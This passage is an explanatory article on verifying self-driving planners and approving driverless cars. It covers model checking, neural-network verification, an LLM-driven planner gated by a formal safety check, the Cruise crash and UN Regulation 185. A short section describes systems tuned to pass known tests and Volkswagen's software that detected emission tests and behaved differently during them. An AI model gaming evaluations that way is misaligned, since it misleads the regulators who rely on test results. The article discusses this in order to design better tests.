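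The Bosch planner is confidential, but the engineers published their tools with a simplified planner of about 100 lines, as *Artifact for "Towards Safe Autonomous Driving"*. After they corrected the two faults in the simplified planner, the checker proved that this planner never ran into a car in front on the model motorway.

The engineers are cautious about what such a proof means for a real car. Their model gives the planner perfect knowledge of its surroundings and moves time forward in steps of one second, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres. A proof is more trustworthy if the model makes traffic more dangerous than it really is. The false alarms this causes can be ruled out by replaying the crashes in the simulator. The engineers tried to make the model err in that direction but haven't established how far they succeeded.

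Computing time also limits what can be verified. A full proof was practical with up to about four other cars, though some runs with three or four went on for weeks without finishing. With up to ten cars, an overnight search could look only a limited number of steps ahead, which can reveal a crash but can't rule one out.

### Why neural networks are harder

A neural network is also a program, so in principle the same tools could check it. The difficulty is the number of cases. Take an invented network with one input, the speed x at which the car is closing on an obstacle, and two neurons:

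a = max(0, x − 2)

b = max(0, x − 2.5)

y = 1 + a − b

The car brakes if y is above zero, and we want to prove that it brakes at every closing speed from 2 to 4 metres a second. A fast method called interval bound propagation calculates each neuron's range separately. It finds that *a* lies between 0 and 2 and *b* between 0 and 1.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 3. That range includes values below zero, so the proof fails.

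But the car does always brake. The true range of y is only 1 to 1.5, because *a* is lowest when x is 2 and *b* is highest when x is 4, and x can't be both at once. We can complete the proof by splitting the inputs. The method gives a range of 0.5 to 2 for speeds from 2 to 3, and 0.5 to 2.5 for speeds from 3 to 4. Both ranges are above zero, so the car brakes at every speed from 2 to 4.

Splitting one input's range in half gives two cases to check. A planner that receives the position and speed of 20 objects has about 80 inputs, and halving the range of each gives 2⁸⁰ cases, or about a million billion billion. Good tools split only where it helps, but nobody knows a method that avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes the same trade-off in systems that combine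 neural networks with logical rules. Exact verification is NP-hard, which roughly means that the computation needed can grow explosively with the size of the problem, so one recent framework uses interval bounds, even though it will then fail to prove some true properties.

A second problem, which faster computers wouldn't solve, is how to state the requirement. For a planner with a world model, engineers can write "if a pedestrian is on the crossing, give way". An end-to-end network receives millions of pixel values, and there is no formula for which combinations of them represent a pedestrian. Researchers therefore tend to prove properties they can state, such as that slightly altering an image won't change the network's output. This is useful against tampering and sensor noise, but a network that overlooks a pedestrian in the original image and in every slightly altered copy still passes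 the test.

### Checking the proposal instead of the planner

If engineers can't verify a learned planner, they can instead verify each decision before the car acts on it. This idea predates the current networks. *From Specifications to Behavior* (2019) describes how a standard model checker can check the manoeuvres a planner might choose against traffic rules written in temporal logic.

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, apply it to a large language model, which is about as hard to verify as a planner can be. Their system works like this:

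1. Software describes the scene in words, including the lanes and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles.
2. The language model returns a ranked list of actions, usually three, such as "accelerate and move to the right lane".
3. The system translates each action into temporal logic. "Accelerate", for example, means that acceleration stays above 0.2 m/s². It can then add formal traffic rules to the action.
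4. Starting with the model's favourite, it computes every state the car could reach while performing the action and removes those that break a rule or overlap with space that another vehicle may occupy.
5. If no states are left at some moment, it rejects the action and tries the next. If every action fails, the car follows a fail-safe path, which the system has been calculating in parallel and which normally brings the car to a stop.

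In one example, a car was approaching a junction in a German town at 28 km/h, and the researchers had told the language model to "drive faster". The model first suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane. This failed because the vehicle ahead would be in the way, leaving the car with no reachable states after 2.4 seconds. The second suggestion also failed, but the third, to slow down in the same lane, passed. When the researchers added three traffic rules, none of the suggestions passed. One rule required a safe distance and another forbade abrupt braking, and the car was already going too fast to obey both, so it used the fail-safe path.

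The exact set of reachable states is usually too hard to compute, so the system uses a somewhat larger one. If this larger set is empty, the action is certainly unsafe, but an action can pass the check even when there is no path that a real car could drive. The strict guarantee therefore comes from the fail-safe path.

Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, another driving system based on a language model, on a simulated motorway. They used three combinations of number of lanes and traffic density, with 30 runs of each. Some versions of SanDRA assumed that other vehicles would do the most likely thing, and others allowed for everything those vehicles might do within set limits.

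| System | Runs without a collision | Steps (out of 30) with no collision and no broken rule | Steps spent on fail-safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | 8–12 | – |
| SanDRA, likely behaviour, no traffic rules | 73–83% | 11–15 | 7% |
| SanDRA, likely behaviour, traffic rules | 97–100% | 20 | 25–26% |
| SanDRA, all allowed behaviour, no traffic rules | 100% | 13–17 | 4–8% |
| SanDRA, all allowed behaviour, traffic rules | 100% | 20–21 | 26–27% |

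The versions that allowed for everything had no collisions in 180 runs, as the theory predicts, but each run lasted only six seconds, so together they cover 18 minutes of driving. Even the best version broke some rule in almost a third of its steps, partly because many runs began with the car too close to the one ahead. It also covered about a quarter less distance than DiLu. With the weakest version, the check didn't reliably help. In the lightest traffic, DiLu avoided collisions in 93 per cent of its runs, and this version of SanDRA did so in 83 per cent.

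Speed is a more practical obstacle. The check took 0.033 seconds on average, in which a car at 50 km/h travels half a metre. GPT-4o, the language model in the motorway tests, took 5.56 seconds to make its suggestions, in which the same car would travel 77 metres. The simulation was presumably paused during that time, since the car was meant to update its decision five times a second. A smaller model on a local computer took 0.67 seconds. Checking all twelve possible actions in random order, without a language model, was faster than using either model, so the language model adds a preference among safe actions but doesn't save time. Lin and colleagues haven't yet tested the system in a real car.

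With a layer of this kind, part of the verification happens during the drive. In Baum and Laux's terms the layer is a gate, because it must approve each suggestion before the car acts on it, and it does so far faster than a human supervisor could. The supervisor is then software, but people still write its rules and can verify the layer before the system is approved, which is a much smaller job than verifying a language model.

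The layer also needs a world model, so a manufacturer that adds the layer to an end-to-end network must also run separate perception software. This brings back some of the complexity that the single network was meant to remove.

### The gap that no planner proof closes

Everything so far assumes that the world model is right. Let V be the event that the car breaks a given rule during an hour of driving, and C the event that its world model is correct in every respect that matters to the rule. Then

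P(V) = P(V | C) · P(C) + P(V | not C) · P(not C)

No probability is greater than 1, so

P(V) ≤ P(V | C) + P(not C)

A perfect proof about the planner makes the first term on the right zero but does not change the second term, the chance that the world model is wrong.

Suppose the world model contains a relevant error once in 100,000 hours. The proof then guarantees only that the car breaks the rule in at most one hour out of 100,000. The true figure is probably lower, because many errors do no harm. But Mobileye's 2017 paper sets a target of one death per billion hours, which would allow at most one in 10,000 of these errors to end in a death. The planner proof can't show whether the system meets that limit, because it applies only when the world model is correct.

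A safety layer that relies on the same perception software has the same gap. A layer with its own sensors and software could catch some errors, as long as the two systems don't tend to fail in the same situations.

### The Cruise crash

The crash that led to Cruise losing its driverless permits in October 2023 shows what can happen in this gap. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and Cruise removed confidential details from Exponent's report before publishing it. The table follows the reconstruction in Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which combines the timelines in the two reports. The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had just set off side by side at a green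 light.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | On the road | In the Cruise car's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | A pedestrian crosses the car's lane on the far side of the junction, against her signal | Predicts that she will be clear in time and speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | Has predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but doesn't consider a collision between them |
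| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | Keeps its speed, and loses steady track of her about a second later |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | Speeds up slightly |
| −0.25 | | Orders braking and steering, because something is occupying the road |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) | Records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | The car stops, with her underneath | |
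| 1.83 | The car moves off again | Begins to pull over |
| 5.8 | | Treats the slipping wheel as a fault and starts to slow down |
| 8.8 | The car stops after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) | |

Cruise had designed the car's response to a collision to depend on what it had hit and where. After some collisions it was to stay put, and after others to pull over to the side of the road and reach a minimal risk condition. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, because a vehicle stopped in a live lane can cause a second crash. Here it did harm because a person was under the car. The pedestrian had been close to the bodywork, in an area where the lidar couldn't detect objects properly, which contributed to the software's mistake about where the impact was. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car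 also failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Pulling over would therefore have achieved little even if nobody had been hurt.

Remote staff couldn't have prevented the dragging. They connected within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already pulling over.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. That is true of the first part of the timeline, but the tracking failed in the critical last two seconds.

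A proof that the planner never drives over a person in its world model would have remained valid throughout the dragging, because the world model had no person there. A safety layer using the same world model would presumably have approved the pullover too.

But the world model explains only part of the crash. The software had located the pedestrian when it accelerated towards her. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed or take other action as necessary to keep the pedestrian safe. Cruise could have argued that predicting her path satisfied this requirement. People could have settled how to interpret the rule before approval and then checked the planner against that interpretation.

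The car was also slow to brake. Exponent found that it could have avoided hitting her if it had started braking when she entered its lane. This is plausible, because stopping from 18.4 mph within 6.6 metres requires braking at about 5 m/s², or about 7 m/s² if the brakes take a fifth of a second to respond.

Engineers can also write rules that depend on less of the world model. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote assistant's permission before it moved again. If the car must stay still after any collision until a person has looked at the scene, the software only has to detect that a collision happened, which it did. It does not have to work out where the impact was. However, more cars would stand in traffic after trivial bumps, and a remote assistant can also misjudge the scene. Cruise did change its software, and NHTSA records that the company filed a recall in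 November 2023 because its cars might pull over after a collision when they should remain stationary.

### Situations nobody foresaw

According to Koopman, some Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian in such a crash, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". They had some grounds for thinking the situation rare, since Cruise says this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. Exponent found no fault in the hardware or software that would explain the crash, and the system worked as designed in a situation the design didn't cover.

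Prakken's objection about unpredictable inputs applies here. The model checker found its two motorway crashes by combining familiar events, but a model that contains only cars that drive, brake and change lanes will never produce a scenario in which a person is trapped under a car.

Engineers can still decide what the car should do when its information stops making sense. For instance, a rule could require a car that loses track of a nearby person to assume she is still close until it has evidence that she isn't. This would have covered the Cruise crash without anyone foreseeing a hit-and-run. It would also make the car hesitate whenever someone disappeared behind a parked van, so people would have to choose how long the assumption should last.

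### What is left after an update?

How much of a proof survives an update depends on which part of the software has changed.

Engineers have to rerun the model checker whenever they change a hand-written planner. The Bosch and Cariad engineers designed their tools for repeated checking, and aimed for runs of about two minutes after each code change, four hours overnight, and five days or more before a release. The tools read each new version of the code automatically, but someone has to extend the motorway model if the planner starts using a new kind of information. Running times are hard to predict, because a tiny change in the code can double or triple them.

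Retraining a neural network changes its weights, so any proof about the old weights no longer applies. This is a strong argument for a separate safety layer, because a manufacturer can retrain the planner without affecting a proof about the layer. That proof still depends on the layer's assumptions, which new tyres or weaker brakes can make false even if the software is unchanged.

An update to the perception software leaves the planner's proof intact but changes P(not C), the chance that the world model is wrong. A new network may detect more pedestrians on average and still miss some that the old one detected. By RAND's formula, to show with 95 per cent confidence that relevant errors occur less than once in 100,000 hours, a manufacturer needs about 300,000 hours without such an error. A hundred cars driving day and night would take 125 days to log those hours, and a company that updates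 its software every month would have replaced the network four times by then. Replaying recorded sensor data through the new network is much quicker, but the recordings contain only situations the cars have already encountered.

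## What must a manufacturer show before approval today?

A manufacturer that replaces its perception software every month can't log enough error-free hours with each version, so an approval authority has to rely on other evidence. Countries had no common rules on what evidence to require for driverless vehicles in general until 24 June 2026, when the UN's forum for vehicle rules (WP.29) adopted two closely matched texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain (ODD), which means Level 3 and above.

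### Whom do the new rules bind?

UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 share most of their technical content but belong to different treaties. No. 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, which the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. Each requires an authority to approve a vehicle before sale and recognises approvals granted by the others. GTR No. 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a GTR as a non-binding template, with each country deciding whether and how to turn it into national law.

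No manufacturer can yet hold an approval under Regulation No. 185, because it isn't in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 Agreement on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, but it won't bind any member that has objected or has given notice that it won't apply the Regulation from that date.

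The GTR may never become law in some of the countries that helped write it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that members should start a national process to adopt a GTR, and must give written reasons if they find they can't. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations. China has told the other delegations that its national rules build on the draft GTR but add more detail.

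### What goes into a safety case?

The central document is the safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that the automated driving system (ADS) poses no unreasonable risk. Here is how an invented safety case might deal with overtaking cyclists:

1. The claim is that the car leaves cyclists enough room throughout its ODD.
2. The argument is that it will do so if its world model puts the cyclist in the right place and its planner then keeps the required gap.
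3. The evidence about the world model comes from track tests with dummy cyclists and from recorded drives.
4. The evidence about the planner is a model checker's proof, or else a million simulated overtakings without a violation.

The evidence in step 3 concerns how likely the world model is to be wrong, and a proof about the planner cannot reduce that likelihood. In step 4, the manufacturer can offer a proof or a large enough set of simulations, and the authority has to judge whether that evidence is convincing.

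The authority also examines the company. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning the processes and responsibilities for finding and managing risks from development until long after sale. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company check this system periodically. Under the draft guidance on the UN rules, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an online collection of regulatory documents, the authority checks that the company's safety policy covers who is responsible for safety, what shows the company's commitment, and how it involves its staff. Such an audit might have caught Uber's failure to check on its test operators, which no test of the car would have revealed.

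Testing combines simulation, closed tracks and real traffic. The manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible, for example by braking a real car on a wet track and comparing the stopping distance with the simulated one. The manufacturer also draws up the list of scenarios to test. Regulators audit whether that list covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, and they may ask for demonstrations or further tests.

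Some requirements concern the driving itself. According to Sidley, the draft GTR stated that the ADS's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that, when a collision is unavoidable, the ADS "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Uber's test car in Tempe would have failed the second requirement, because its engineers had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe. The first requirement prohibits only collisions that the ADS causes, so, much like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), it allows for crashes that are not the ADS's fault. The ADS must also obey traffic law. Sidley found no quantitative performance limits in the draft, such as a minimum distance from cyclists.

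The drafters chose to rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting during use than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, described the texts this way to WP.29 in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### Who is the competent and careful driver?

No. 185 requires, "as a general concept", that an ADS be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Applying that standard requires knowing, for example, how quickly such a driver brakes.

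Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car can brake at 7 m/s². A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops after about 24 metres and misses her. A driver who reacts in one second needs about 28 metres and hits her at roughly 22 km/h. An ADS that hits her has fallen short if the benchmark is the first driver, but may have done as well as anyone could expect if the benchmark is the second.

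A proposal for the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets the manufacturer choose whether to compare the ADS with a model of a reference driver, a set of good driving behaviours, or both. The manufacturer must explain its choice, and the authority shouldn't presume that one approach is better. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard using different benchmarks. An authority can challenge a benchmark chosen for convenience only if it has enough expertise to recognise it.

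Some authorities have tried to make the benchmark more concrete. The British government's consultation on its Statement of Safety Principles (2026) reports that, for automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess learners.

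An examiner's judgement is easier for the public to understand than a failure rate, but it is riskier to rely on when the driver is software rather than a person. An examiner who sees a learner stop properly for one school bus can reasonably assume that the learner will recognise the next one, whereas software may stop for one bus and drive past another because of a difference no human would notice. According to the British consultation, if a vehicle shows careful and competent behaviour, automated vehicles as a group will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. That is plausible only if examiners see enough of the vehicle's behaviour, including in rare situations.

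Many people also want a higher standard than "competent and careful". When an earlier British government proposed that standard, 56 per cent of respondents agreed and 39 per cent disagreed, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. The present government replies that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It adds that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and it expects a stricter test to delay the safety benefits.

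### Must anyone inspect the decision logic?

The manufacturer must give evidence about how the vehicle behaves and how the company manages risk. Neither the official summaries nor the lawyers' accounts of the UN texts mention a duty to write formal behavioural rules or submit the planner for verification, and Sidley notes that the draft GTR doesn't mandate any specific technology. A manufacturer can include a proof about the planner in its evidence, and an authority that finds the rest unconvincing might ask to see more of the design, but the framework appears to allow approval without the proof or the closer look.

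A Japanese paper from October 2026 supports this reading. Japan wants the group to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan is concerned about limited visibility into how these systems make decisions, whether their behaviour can be reproduced, and how to find the cause of an accident. If No. 185 already required authorities to inspect decision logic, these systems would have great difficulty passing, and the group would have less to discuss. France's expert raised a similar concern in 2022, telling the same UN working party that people must be able to check that AI systems function properly, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

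In its 2021 draft approval file for automated shuttles, the European Commission asked manufacturers how they determine the automated driving system's logic and asked for an outline of the software architecture. An examiner can use the outline to see whether a separate safety layer checks the planner's output, but not whether the planner gives way to cyclists.

According to a British paper from September 2026, some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. The paper raises the question of whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. The guidance may help authorities fill the gaps, but it can't add obligations, and WP.29 won't vote on it before March 2027, about two months after the Regulation is due to take effect.

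### What happens after approval?

The manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles and report safety-relevant events to the authority. UN News (2026) adds that each vehicle must carry a data storage system so investigators can see what happened. The authority should then not have to depend entirely on the company's account after a crash like the one in San Francisco.

Crashes are too rare to reveal every problem early, so researchers are looking for warning signs in ordinary driving. The European Commission presented tests of several measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that a crash is ranked as riskier than a normal stretch of driving about 88 times in 100. However, these recordings come from human drivers,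 and an ADS that keeps a perfect distance from a vehicle it detects may still fail to detect the next one.

Software changes are harder to fit into this scheme. In 2022, the carmakers' international association supported the working party's view that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval also needs approval. On that view, a car that kept learning after sale would need a new approval every time its software changed, which would in practice rule out such learning. The next year, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an expert from the UN's telecommunications agency advised the group to consider banning such learning in vehicles. Both statements predate No. 185, and neither is a clause in it.

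The Netherlands proposes a more permissive approach for AI software that the manufacturer retrains. The authority would audit how the company handles its training data, tests new models and controls changes, rather than approve each update separately. This would let manufacturers fix dangerous faults quickly, but it would also rely heavily on the company's process, because retraining a planner invalidates any earlier proof about it. A middle course would let a company retrain freely as long as a verified safety layer stayed the same, and require a new check if that layer changed.

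### How do the other regimes compare?

UN Regulation No. 157, the older rule for Level 3 lane keeping, shows that an approval rule can be much more specific. Its original version, for speeds up to 60 km/h, requires the system to avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in if the time to collision is greater than

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. If the other car is 10 metres a second slower, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The requirement applies if the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. A computer can decide whether the car met this rule without any access to its planner. But the formula covers only one kind of event on one kind of road, and writing equally exact rules for a city would take far longer.

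EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, sets performance requirements and tests, and also requires documents from the manufacturer. According to its preamble (EUR-Lex), the documents are necessary because these systems are so complex. They must show that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. ETSC, a European road-safety group, argued during the drafting that authorities should set the acceptable level of safety and make it stricter over time. The European Commission (2025) explains that the EU can adopt a UN regulation either as a requirement or as an alternative to its own rules, so No. 185 won't necessarily replace Regulation 2022/1426.

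Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a second decision, authorisation, after type approval, which lets Britain judge a car against its own roads and law. A vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The transport secretary decides whether it passes with particular regard to the Statement of Safety Principles, which is still a draft. The proposed principles cover vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users, road conditions, keeping within the limits of the authorisation, and designing for the places where the vehicle will drive. The government must also assess the performance of the whole self-driving fleet every year. The authorisation procedure still awaits a separate consultation.

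In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and none of those standards yet covers how an ADS drives. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes the agency's study of how 81 existing standards apply to new vehicle designs, including those with an ADS. Since July 2026, NHTSA has also been collecting comments for new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and verification. The comment period will run until at least July 2027. A company may write a safety case for its own purposes or to sell abroad, but federal law doesn't require it to wait for anyone to accept one.

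| Regime | What happens beforehand | Human role during driving | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN No. 185 | An authority assesses the safety case, the company's processes and test evidence | Some features need a person ready to take over, others need nobody | The manufacturer reports it, and investigators can use recorded data |
| UN No. 157 | An authority checks the system against set requirements, some of them numerical | The driver must respond to a takeover request | A recorder shows whether the system or the driver was in control |
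| EU 2022/1426 | An authority reviews tests, documents and the safety management system | Nobody drives, though an operator on board or at a distance may help | The manufacturer reports it to the authority |
| Britain (not yet fully in effect) | Type approval, then a government decision on whether the vehicle can drive safely and legally | Either a "user-in-charge" can take over, or a licensed operator is responsible | A regulator can impose sanctions, and independent investigators look for causes |
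| United States (federal) | The manufacturer certifies compliance with general vehicle standards | No federal ADS rule assigns one | Companies report certain crashes to NHTSA, which can seek a recall |

American authorities therefore rely more on what they learn after vehicles are on the road. NHTSA has asked to renew its crash-reporting requirement for another three years, with a lighter burden on companies and a focus on critical safety information. States can fill part of the gap through their permits, as California did when it suspended Cruise's.

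The division of human roles under No. 185 also needs improvement. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a guide by a vehicle-security company, explains that a feature that relies on a person must check that she is ready before it hands over control, and otherwise bring the car to a safe state by itself. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC want the rules to also require that the user be physically able to reach the controls and show a suitable response, and that the ADS give up control gradually and take it back if the car becomes unsafe. These requirements would protect against quick but confused takeovers.

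### Can a car learn the test?

No. 185 relies less on fixed tests partly because a manufacturer can prepare for them. Suppose an authority always tests a car at 40 km/h with a child-sized dummy that steps out from behind a parked van 30 metres ahead. Engineers whose car fails will adjust it until it passes. Even if they don't intend to cheat, they may end up with a car that stops for this dummy at 30 metres but hits a taller one at 28. Some companies do cheat, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them.

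The remedy that the International Transport Forum recommends is to randomise the scenarios. The authority publishes the range of speeds, distances, lighting and types of pedestrian, waits until the manufacturer has finalised the software, and then draws the actual tests at random. If the car fails in a share p of that range, the chance that n random tests reveal at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

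| Share of the range in which the car fails | Random tests needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the set of tests is fixed, the chance of finding a fault can be zero however often the authority repeats them. The authority could run 59 tests on a track but would need simulation for 2,995, which is one reason a simulator's credibility matters so much. The engineers can still tune the car to the published range, but that is harmless if the range matches real traffic, because the easiest way to pass is then to make the car drive well.

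Random tests have drawbacks too. Most random draws are easy, so the authority has to draw dangerous combinations more often. If a car fails and the engineers fix it, they need a new set of tests because they already know the old ones. A manufacturer that fails may complain that its rival had an easier draw, which could be especially awkward in the United States, where federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective. Random tests also miss any situation outside the range they are drawn from, such as a trapped pedestrian if the range doesn't include one.

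Under a safety case, a manufacturer may be tempted to leave difficult scenarios off its own list. An authority that audits the list and then adds random tests of its own guards against both this omission and the design of systems merely to pass known tests.

### Outcomes or explicit rules?

Supporters of outcome-based approval argue that regulators shouldn't choose the technology. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA welcomes the UN rules because suppliers can support different designs without committing to one technical solution. CLEPA represents those suppliers, so it has an interest in keeping the market open, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. If regulators had required a hand-written planner in 2020, they might have excluded learned systems that later turned out to be safer.

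Those who prefer explicit rules point out that a phrase such as "unreasonable risk" is vague enough for everyone to agree to it while interpreting it differently. The manufacturer proposes its interpretation in a long safety case, which outsiders may never see, and a small authority has to find the weak step in an argument that a large company's engineers spent years on. With a published formula, every company faces the same requirement, and outsiders can see it.

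China has moved some way towards explicit rules by presenting a method for testing compliance with traffic law. The method divides driving into 12 core tasks and applies 398 evaluation criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*. The tests use simulation, closed sites and real roads, but they still check only behaviour.

A government could go further and publish its traffic law in machine-readable form, as formulas with official values for terms such as "sufficient distance". Today each manufacturer has to translate the law of every country it sells in. The UN rule on driver-assistance systems, No. 171 (EUR-Lex copy), states that these systems might not fully comply with traffic rules because the rules are so complex and vary so much between countries. The rule relies on the driver to comply where the system does not.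 Driverless cars have nobody to do this, so the case for an official translation is stronger for them.

An error in an official translation could affect every fleet in the country at once, whereas a manufacturer that misreads a rule affects only its own. Legislators would also have to say whether the formula or the statute prevails when they differ. Some legal terms are too vague to define fully, as the review of German motorway rules found, so a government that set a number for every term would be making new law in those cases.

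An authority could instead publish formulas for the clearer rules and accept them as one way to comply. A manufacturer that met the official distance rule would need no further argument about distance, while another could use a different rule if it justified the choice in its safety case. The authority could test compliance without a readable planner, even if a single neural network did all the driving. It could draw 3,000 cut-ins at random, run them in a simulator it trusted, and have a computer count how often the car broke the official rule. It would still have to decide how many violations to accept.
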